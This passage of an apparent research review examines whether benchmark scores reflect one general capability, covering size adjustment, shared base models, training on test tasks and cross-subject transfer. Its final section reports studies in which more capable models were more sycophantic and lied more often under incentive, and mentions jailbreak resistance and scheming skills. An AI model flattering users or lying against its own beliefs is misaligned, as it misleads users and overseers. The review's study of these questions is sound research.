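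Kearns also calls the general factor a proxy for model size, but in his own standard model, size explains less than half (47%) of the variance in the dominant factor. In the earlier studies he criticises, size explains 49% of the variance in Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor (a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size) and 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

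His other evidence doesn't settle the question either. Adding size improved the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, by about 3,300 points for the transformed scores. So size helps to predict the scores, but this would be true under both the single-ability and shared-input explanations. The version without size did slightly better on measures of how well a model reproduces the correlations between tasks.

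Kearns also tested whether his factors predict performance on a new task. He left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the bottom 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how it related to those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method and 1.47 for observational scaling laws, which use principal components. His method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, working out when an event could have happened, accounted for 70% of the difference in average error.

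The improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). Kearns's test treats the two sets of errors as independent, although both methods predicted the same tasks. A test that pairs the errors by task is more sensitive, but with his published figures it gives *p* ≈ 0.18, which is still not significant.

The same experiment provides evidence that the general factor reflects substantially more than model size. Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56, more than twice that of either method based on other test scores. A model's scores on other tasks therefore provide a great deal of information beyond its size.

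### Which skills follow size

Hardy and colleagues separated the effect of size on general performance from its effects on particular skills. They used the best structure from their comparison, which has a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and estimated how each factor changes with the logarithm of parameter count. They controlled for how each model was tuned and who submitted it.

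| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in parameters | Slope reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

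The general factor rises strongly with model size. Knowledge scores rise more with size than the general factor alone would predict, which fits *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, where factual recall improves steeply with size. Larger models also tend to score higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but almost entirely because they tend to be better in general.

Tuning is much more strongly associated with instruction following. Models submitted with a chat template, a standard format for conversations that usually indicates instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor, 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor and 0.66 lower on the GPQA factor. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causal. If tuning does cause these differences, though, a developer's decision can raise one skill and lower another in ways that the model's size and general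 factor would not predict.

Slope reliability measures how consistent the effect of size is. If *β* is the average slope and *τ* is the standard deviation of the slope across repeated estimates or conditions, it equals

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$$

A reliability of 0.97 means the slope typically varies by 18% of its average. For original leaderboard scores, the reliability was 0.53 and the slope varied by 94% of its average. The knowledge slope has a reliability of 0.57 and is nearly as variable, so its exact size is uncertain.

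Hardy and colleagues note that the 0.97 and 0.53 figures are not directly interchangeable, so the contrast between them is less dramatic than it appears. The figure for original scores reflects differences between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning. Differences in how benchmarks respond to model size account for 30% of its instability. The general factor is a single quantity, so such differences can't lower its reliability.

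The two figures also measure different kinds of consistency. In the paper's appendix, the spread of the general factor's slope comes from repeated random samples of questions. The published code allows contributors to differ in their average level but not in how much their models benefit from size. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that the slope doesn't depend on which questions were sampled, but poor evidence that all contributors gain equally from larger models. In the original scores, the gaps between contributors widened as models grew.

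### Fine-tunes of the same base model

Many of the modified versions on the leaderboard are fine-tunes, which are base models that people have trained a little further. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture and found that they came from only six base models. Shared origins aren't always clear from the models' names. For example, the paper's tests confirmed that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

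Suppose 4,000 entries come from 100 base models, with 40 entries each. If the size-adjusted residuals of entries from the same base correlate at 0.6, the average residual is only as precise as it would be with

$$\frac{4000}{1 + (40 - 1) \times 0.6} \approx 164$$

independent models. An analysis that counts all 4,000 would report standard errors about five times too small.

Fine-tunes can also make skills look more closely related. All fine-tunes of a 7-billion-parameter base model have about the same number of parameters, so a size adjustment gives them the same predicted score on each test. If the base had unusually good training data, most of its fine-tunes will score above the prediction on many tests. A popular base can have hundreds of fine-tunes, so much of the correlation between residuals may reflect the quality of a few base models.

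Hardy and colleagues partly correct for this with a random effect for each contributor, which estimates how far that contributor's models tend to lie above or below what their size and tuning predict. Because the method treats this shift as shared, fifty similar fine-tunes from one account count for less than fifty unrelated models. After the other controls, contributors accounted for about 3% of the variance in the factors.

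The correction doesn't account for different people fine-tuning the same base model. If a hundred users each submit one fine-tune of the same Llama model, the method treats those models as independent. Hardy and colleagues include architecture and model generation when they divide up the variance in leaderboard scores but not when they estimate the slopes in the table, though they note that the slope analysis could include such effects. Grouping models by base as well as contributor would probably widen the uncertainty around the slopes.

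Kearns doesn't group related models. This makes the number of factors he found less certain, because he chose it by parallel analysis, which treats all the models as independent. If the effective sample were a few hundred, the random eigenvalues would be more spread out, and some of the smaller factors might not have passed the test.

### Over-adjustment

Adjustment can remove part of the effect a researcher wants to study. *Not always towards the null* explains that over-adjustment in epidemiology usually means controlling for a step on the path between a cause and its effect. For example, a study of whether smoking shortens lives would miss much of the harm if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs.

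The benchmark-specific slopes in *AI Cartography* resemble this kind of comparison. They measure how size affects a skill apart from its effect on the general factor, which is reasonable to measure but isn't the total effect. Taking the slope of −0.08 for IFEval to mean that larger models follow instructions no better would repeat the mistake in the smoking study.

Such an adjustment doesn't always shrink an effect, as the title of *Not always towards the null* suggests. Suppose better training data raises general ability and gives mathematics an extra boost, while size raises only general ability. If a small model and a large model have the same general ability, the small one probably had better data, so it will tend to be better at mathematics. Larger size would then appear to make models worse at mathematics, even though it doesn't. This could produce a small negative slope like the one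 for IFEval.

Removing size from the correlations between skills creates a related problem, because it also removes whatever differences in ability size caused. Kearns's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose one real ability correlates with every task at 0.8, and size explains 47% of its variance, as it does for his dominant factor. Two tasks then correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. Size explains 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30 of the variance in each task, and the correlation after adjusting for size is

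$$\frac{0.64 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.48$$

This matches the correlation he found. If the single-ability explanation is right, the adjustment removed nearly half of the variation in that ability, and the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is not evidence against it. But the calculation gives the same result if the common factor is training compute acting on 19 separate abilities, so the identification problem remains.

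If model size worked only through one general ability, its effect on each skill should be proportional to how strongly that skill depends on the ability. AI Cartography reports a larger effect on knowledge than this predicts, so size probably does more than raise a single ability. Larger models may also have more room to store facts.

Over-adjustment is worst among the strongest models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their data from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2023 with the best from late 2024 to early 2025. The later model used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, and they estimate that this increase alone could account for the whole improvement on MMLU-Pro. Adjusting for compute in a series of such models would remove almost all the progress measured by a capability index, leaving mainly noise and differences between developers.

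Whether an adjustment removes too much depends on the research question. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses the same residual method but adjusts for a model's performance on the kind of data it was trained on, rather than for its size. This would be a poor way to look for a general ability, because performance is a direct result of ability. But it suits the paper's question, which is whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test also does so on others.

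### What could produce the remaining correlation

The number of training tokens is the most obvious other factor that could explain the correlations among the 19 tasks, followed by data quality and developer skill.

Mertens and colleagues show that differences between developers can be large even after adjusting for compute. They predicted MMLU-Pro scores from compute, release period and developer. Depending on the sample, developers accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation. The estimates imply that, to reach the same score as small developers' models, Microsoft's models needed about one-sixtieth of the compute and DeepSeek's a little under half. If a DeepSeek model would score 50%, a Microsoft model with the same compute and release period would score about 75%.

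Such an advantage may come from better data, better engineering or a teacher model, which is a stronger model whose answers the new model is trained on. The effect of a teacher model is particularly easy to miss because the formula for compute includes only the new model's training. A small model could learn many skills from a teacher and appear unusually efficient at all of them.

Between 32% and 47% of the variation was specific to individual models, so developer averages don't capture it. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. Some of this difference must be noise or specialisation in the kinds of question in MMLU-Pro. If much of it comes from generally better data, that data would raise many test scores together and leave a correlation like Kearns's.

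Some of the efficiency is specific to one subject. On MATH Level 5, the corresponding gap between models was 186-fold, and the developer also mattered somewhat more than on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics. That would weaken the correlation between mathematics and other skills, unless the same developers also invested heavily in those skills.

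The tests' shared format may be another common cause. All 19 of Kearns's tasks are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard scores a model by which answer letter it gives the highest probability. A model that handles this format well scores higher on every task, whatever its reasoning ability. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended questions.

Mertens and colleagues' data could help separate these possibilities. They analyse MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 separately, but their regressions give each model a residual on both tests after accounting for compute, release period and developer. If those residuals were uncorrelated, compute and differences between developers would be enough to explain why the two scores rise together. A strong correlation would point to something that varies among one developer's models, such as the quality of each model's data or a general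 ability that compute only partly determines.

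## Experiments and comparisons that hold the starting model fixed

Adjusting scores for size or compute accounts only for inputs that researchers have measured. Training copies of one model differently, as in the earlier example of adding only mathematics problems, also holds unmeasured inputs fixed, because all the copies share the same pretraining.

Ideally, researchers would train a large model from scratch several times and change one input each time, but few can afford that. Most change only the last stage, fine-tuning, or compare models that others have fine-tuned from the same base.

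### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it the test's questions. They might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of web text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes models hard to compare because some have had far more of it than others.

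They tested 56 base models from 2021 to 2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. For each test, they fitted the regression

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* its training compute and *r* the score from guessing. Models score at chance until the logarithm of their compute reaches *c*ₑ, and then accuracy rises at rate *α*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and *ε* is noise. The coefficient *θ* is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

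That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The cut-off date is roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining. Moving the cut-off to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. Older models, some of which had started at chance level, improved much more than newer ones, which gained little. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was not statistically significant on either test.

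In a closely related regression in the paper's appendix, the remaining gap was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU result is compatible with at most a small remaining lead. The GSM8K result is less precise and is compatible with a lead of up to about 6 points, a third of the original one.

The reverse experiment used only the older models. The researchers fine-tuned copies of them on the task data and compared these with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than newer models had led older ones, so task data can produce a gap of that size. The lead disappeared again when the researchers trained both groups further on the task.

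Task data can also make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose half the models in a sample are newer and score 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than the older half at equal compute. Within each half, the two scores are unrelated and have standard deviations of 5 and 12 points. Pooling the halves gives a correlation of 0.36, even though compute is constant and the task data for the two tests came from separate collections. Removing the time trend would eliminate this correlation, but developers also differ in how much task data they use at any one time. Before the equal fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, whose pretraining included instruction data, scored much higher for their compute than Meta's Llama 2 or the Pythia research models. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

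### Knowledge and answer format

A further test shows that much of the MMLU lead came from the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), a model's choice is normally taken to be the full answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on these benchmarks when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with the options listed under letters, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Scoring MMLU by the probability of full answers removed the lead.

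Newer models were most likely better at answering multiple-choice questions, which would raise their scores on every test in that format, including Kearns's 19 reasoning tasks. Memorising leaked MMLU questions alone would not explain their advantage on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag questions, and if they had known more, their lead on MMLU should have survived the change of format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the answer format. The newer models may therefore have been better at mathematics, and the older ones may have caught up by learning it. Whether the older models learned mathematics or only the answer format, release date was a proxy for training on mathematics data.

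### Limits of the equal-preparation method

The method works only if the extra training is enough to make earlier differences in preparation irrelevant and doesn't damage some models more than others. Fine-tuning at the usual learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, made several newer models worse, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. As a check, they gave each newer model the rate that suited it best and left the older models as they were. This moved the gap on MMLU only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

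The results were less clear on five harder benchmarks, where newer models always led at equal compute. The same fine-tuning data removed the lead almost completely on GPQA and MuSR, and cut it by 40% on BIG-Bench Hard, to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. The lead shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, and remained significant on both.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their data didn't match these two tests closely enough. For example, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the training questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. That is a small change, though, and the 1.6-point gap could still be real. Newer models may also have improved in ways that task data doesn't explain.

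A separate analysis of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models gave much the same result as the analysis of base models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't measure how much task data contributes to recent gains. But it is strong evidence that task-related data caused part of the apparent effect of release date in that period.

Compute also predicted scores better once the models had equal preparation. In the appendix regression, compute and the date variable together explained 93% of the variance in MMLU scores after fine-tuning. If a general ability drives those scores, adjusting for compute would remove almost all of the variation in that ability.

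### Treating the base model as a common cause

Thousands of public models are fine-tunes of a few base models, so researchers can compare models that started from the same one. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B scores 61% on BIG-Bench Hard and 29% on MATH Level 5, while Llama-3-8B scores 46% and 5%. Their fine-tunes start from these levels, so in a pooled sample the two scores would correlate even if fine-tuning changed each independently. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a common cause and look for relationships between capabilities among models that share a base.

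They used more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with scores on six benchmarks. The leaderboard doesn't reliably record which base model each one started from, so they inferred it from the model's name, architecture and parameter count.

In a preliminary analysis, Jin and colleagues found that the pattern of correlations depends on the base model. They calculated the three main components of the scores among the fine-tunes of each of eight popular bases. For five bases, these components described nearly the same pattern, but the patterns for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were clearly different. A factor analysis of the whole leaderboard therefore mixes several patterns.

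The main method first groups models by base model. Models in a group share the same pretraining, so their scores differ only because of what people did afterwards. Within each group, independent component analysis then finds combinations of scores that vary independently of one another. Each combination should reflect something that changes separately during fine-tuning, such as the amount of instruction data.

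The next step is to look for an order among the skills. Suppose better instruction following makes a model better at mathematics, but not the reverse. Changes that start in instruction following will then show up in both skills, while changes that start in mathematics will show up only there. The algorithm tries every way of matching the independent components across groups, searching for one set of underlying capabilities, in one order, that fits all the base models. The strength of the links between capabilities may differ from one base model to another.

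The best fit came from four bases: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, because including it made the fit worse. They interpret the three factors, in causal order, as:

1. general capability, closest to BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro
2. instruction following, closest to IFEval
3. advanced mathematics, almost identical to MATH Level 5

They also argue that pretraining compute largely determines the first factor, because scores on BIG-Bench Hard rise with compute along an S-shaped curve and fine-tuning changes them little.

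### A direct test of one link

If instruction following improves mathematics, then training a model only to follow instructions should raise its mathematics scores. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four base models on about 500 IFEval prompts with answers written by GPT-4.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH Level 5 before | MATH Level 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
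| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

The IFEval gains are unsurprising, since the training prompts came from that test. Mathematics scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma, even though these two gained most on IFEval. The causal analysis included Llama-3-8B among its four base models, but not Gemma. The difficulty of the mathematics test probably doesn't fully explain the Llama result, because instruction-tuned versions of the same base average 11%. Jin and colleagues had estimated a weaker link for Llama than for Qwen, which fits the direction of the results, but even a weaker link should have produced some gain.

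Even the Qwen gains may have little to do with mathematical ability. The test requires answers in a particular form, and Jin and colleagues note that better instruction following could raise the score by itself. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that IFEval and mathematics scores may also correlate because both tests require models to handle technical notation such as LaTeX. If so, the scores could correlate without either skill causing the other.

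### How stable the three factors are

When Jin and colleagues added fine-tunes of two smaller bases, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the general factor no longer represented general capability. It instead described a trade-off, with BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro on one side and specialised skills such as instruction following on the other. The second and third factors changed little. The new groups were small, with 65 and 94 models, and Jin and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had two almost equally good candidates for the first factor. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that a general capability comes first in the causal order.

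The results also depended on removing badly fine-tuned models. Without this step, the overall pattern was similar, but the fit was considerably worse, and the estimated effect of the first factor on instruction following became slightly negative for Qwen2.5-14B. In a separate analysis of only the mathematics questions from MMLU, the method put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics. Jin and colleagues call this order counterintuitive, and it is a reason to doubt that the method's ordering always reflects how one skill builds on another.

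Holding the base model fixed removes differences in pretraining, but the people who fine-tune models introduce new common causes. A skilled team may buy both good instruction data and good mathematics data, while a careless team may damage both skills. The method assumes that the scores arise from independent sources and that each factor can affect later factors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that two factors might instead be correlated without either causing the other.

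### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct approach is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learned to reproduce correct worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

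| Test | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
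| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both methods raised mathematics scores by about 25 points and science scores by about 14. Reinforcement learning also raised programming scores by 11 points, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 8 and lowered instruction-following scores by 27. The problems and the starting model were the same, so the effect of mathematics training on other skills depended heavily on the method. A survey of more than 20 public reasoning models found a similar difference between the two methods, although those models also differed in other ways.

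Huan and colleagues summarise transfer as the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics tests. For the reinforcement-learning copy, this gives about 80% for other reasoning tests and 29% for non-reasoning tests. Relative gains give a huge weight to tests with a low starting score. ACPBench rose to about six times its original score, and without it the first figure would be about 15%. Without CoQA, the second would be about 5%. All the trained copies scored between 65% and 69% on ACPBench, so the base model may simply have failed to give answers in a form that the scoring program could read. (The paper also prints an average of 60.0% for the reinforcement-learning copy on the four other reasoning tests, but its scores average 51.0%.)

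This problem affects the gains in science and programming less, because the base model already scored 43% and 30%. Those gains are the best evidence in this experiment that mathematics training can help with other subjects.

Huan and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning harms other skills because it moves the model further from its original state. On mathematics questions, the model's internal activity shifted more than twice as far after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning. But on non-reasoning questions the two shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9 on the paper's scale), even though supervised fine-tuning badly damaged performance on those questions and reinforcement learning did not. The size of the shift therefore can't fully explain the harm.

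### Other subjects and other rewards

Transfer from mathematics to programming varies across studies. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. Training on programming helped an instruction-tuned model on most other tasks, but the base version sometimes answered other tests in the rigid format of the programming data, so the scoring program couldn't find its answers. The same training data can therefore appear to transfer or not, depending on whether the model could already format its answers properly.

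*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained separate models, each on one category of computer-generated tasks. Training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8% and on tasks labelled "cognition" by 13.1%, although the model still did poorly on the games. The paper suggests that games teach models to satisfy several constraints at once, which also helps with algebra. But a model that gains more on algebra than on the games it practised may have learned something less specific, such as answering in the required format. Learning the format made rewards rise sharply early in training, because a correctly formatted answer earned 0.2 points and a correct one earned 1.0.

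*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates the two effects better. The researchers trained models to construct counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested them on ordinary mathematics. The base model scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the answer template. Imitation training raised the score to 55%, though much of that gain came from learning the template. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. This 10-point gain is better evidence of transfer, because the model already knew the template and scores varied by only one or two points between training runs.

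The subject of the training may matter less than expected. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model judging the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics. But mathematics training with automatic answer-checking did much less for open-ended writing, which improved substantially only when a model judged the answers.

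The chat result makes it unlikely that the mathematics gains came mainly from learning new mathematics. The base models could probably solve more problems than they did when tested, and several kinds of reinforcement learning helped them do so. Such training might raise many scores together by teaching a general habit, such as checking each step, while the knowledge needed for each subject remained separate.

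### What broad and narrow gains would mean

If training on one skill also improves others, that is evidence against the strictest shared-input explanation, in which parallel spending is the only link between skills. The 11-point programming gain in Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment therefore suggests a real connection, at least for that model and method.

Skills can be connected in this way without one ability driving them all. Mathematics may help programming directly, as in the mutualism model, or both may depend on a narrower skill, such as keeping track of steps. The sizes of the gains can help distinguish these possibilities. If one ability drives every skill, raising it should improve each skill in proportion to how strongly that skill depends on it, whichever subject the training used. Under mutualism, the trained skill should usually gain the most.

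In the same experiment, scores rose by 27 points in competition mathematics, 15 in science, 11 in programming, 3 on medical questions and 1 in instruction following (IFEval). *AI Cartography* found that larger models follow instructions better mainly because they are better in general, so a broad increase in general ability should have raised IFEval by more than one point, unless the mathematics training also harmed instruction following. The gains look more like the result of a strong connection among reasoning tasks than of a rise in one general ability.

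A gain confined to one skill would count against the pure single-ability explanation if the model improved at the skill itself and didn't just learn the test's format. Losses are also hard to interpret. Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen3-14B worse at programming, but it may have done so by overwriting old habits, which would not be evidence of how the skills first developed.

Researchers could remove much of this ambiguity by adding a third copy of the model that learns only how to present answers. They could also test every copy in more than one format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with MMLU. If a copy still outperformed the format-only copy at programming when the format changed, that would be much stronger evidence than a single comparison with the base model.

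### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the transfer experiments use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These models often have trouble with answer formats, so almost any further training can raise many of their scores at once. The most capable models already follow such formats well and would gain much less from this. They have also been trained on mathematics, programming and many other tasks, so more mathematics problems might add little to their general reasoning. But a stronger model might also be better at applying a method from one subject to another. The small-model experiments don't show which effect is larger.

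Results differ even between small models of similar size. Instruction training raised mathematics scores in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Llama-3-8B, and the main experiment on mathematics training used another Qwen model. Pretraining may already have taught Qwen models skills that a little further training can bring out. A result from one model family is therefore weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about a frontier model whose training data is secret.

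Fine-tuning is also a very small part of a model's training. Three passes through the mathematics data in the equal-preparation study came to about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. Adding mathematics throughout pretraining could affect other skills differently. For frontier models, outsiders mostly rely on released scores, which reflect many changes at once. The uneven profiles that Epoch AI found for Claude and GPT-6 Astra are an example. Developers could run a cleaner test by training copies of one frontier model on different subjects and publishing the full set of scores.

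## Safety-relevant skills measured against general capability

Few benchmarks in a capability index test the skills an AI would need for scheming, so researchers have to measure those skills separately and compare them with the index. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). They wanted to know which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, since a developer could advertise such gains as progress on safety.

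### Correlations with a capability score

Ren and colleagues collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same mean and variance. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variance. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute for the 21 models that had known or estimated compute figures.

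| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
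| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. As a yardstick, Ren and colleagues note that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. But a combined score is less noisy than a single test, so a fairer yardstick is how well a thirteenth capability test would correlate with the average of the other 12:

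$$\frac{0.675}{\sqrt{(1 + 11 \times 0.675)/12}} \approx 0.81$$

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are all close to this value, so they behave much like additional capability tests.

The finding about half the benchmarks depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Both are demanding question-answering tests, so their high correlations are unsurprising. WMDP's correlation is negative because its scale is reversed. Hazardous biological knowledge has a correlation of 0.88 with capability, about as high as that of any skill in the table.

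The choice of metric can also affect whether a property seems to follow capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and the second model's is lower only because it is more accurate.

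### Capability or compute

Ren and colleagues analysed base and chat models separately, which partly controls for the type of training, but within each group they pooled models of different ages and families. They report the correlations with compute without using them to adjust the correlations with capability. Their figures allow a rough attempt. Capability and compute correlated at 0.965 among base models. If the same is true of chat models, the partial correlation between ETHICS and capability, holding compute constant, is

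$$\frac{0.822 - 0.816 \times 0.965}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.816^2)(1 - 0.965^2)}} \approx 0.23$$

With 21 models, this is indistinguishable from zero. The same calculation for MACHIAVELLI gives −0.78, stronger than the original correlation, but only −0.52 if capability and compute correlate at 0.90 instead. When two predictors are this strongly correlated, small errors in any of the correlations can change the result substantially. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether capability matters beyond the compute that went into a model.

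### Correlation and slope

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the results on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised related problems. One of them, nostalgebraist, asked about a diagram in the paper that marked a high correlation combined with a high slope as a warning sign for a benchmark. The slope of a regression line equals the correlation times the spread of the benchmark scores, divided by the spread of the capability scores. So once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how much the scores vary.

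Suppose scores rise steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, going from 50% to 52% on one test and from 20% to 90% on another. Both tests have a rank correlation of 1 with capability, but the slope is 35 times as steep on the second. adamk, a co-author of the paper, replied that targeted safety work could still produce a comparatively large gain on the first kind of test, which general progress would not obscure. The slope also matters for forecasting, because a high correlation with the index doesn't show how much a skill will improve.

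Another reader, shash42, argued that capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other, because more capable models tend to be newer and developers have presumably applied more safety research to them. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their newest models, the correlation for WMDP could change sign. adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causes, and thought the method made most sense within one model family or among models built with the same techniques.

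A correlation may not last, even without a deliberate change. For example, adamk and colleagues report that TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale among weaker models than among recent ones, and they thought sycophancy might change in the same way.

### Ability and inclination

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral norm, while the sycophancy test measures how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge are more likely to correlate with capability, but warn against assuming this without measuring it. The warning is justified, because the correlation of −0.67 for sycophancy shows that tendencies can correlate with capability too. In this case, more capable models were more sycophantic. One possible reason is that developers trained them more heavily to please users.

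Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the accuracy of models' beliefs separately from their honesty. For each of 1,500 examples, they asked neutral questions to find out what a model believed. They also gave it a prompt with an incentive to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They counted a lie if the model's response to that prompt contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

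The negative correlation could arise even if larger models are no more inclined to lie. A model is scored as lying only when it contradicts a consistent belief, and every other example counts as honest. Suppose all models lie on 40% of the questions on which they have a consistent belief. A weak model with such beliefs on half the questions would lie on 20% of all questions, and a strong model with beliefs on 90% would lie on 36%. Their honesty scores would be 80% and 64%, even though they are equally inclined to lie. The study also didn't adjust for release date or developer, and differences between developers can be large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27% of the examples and Grok 2 on 63%.

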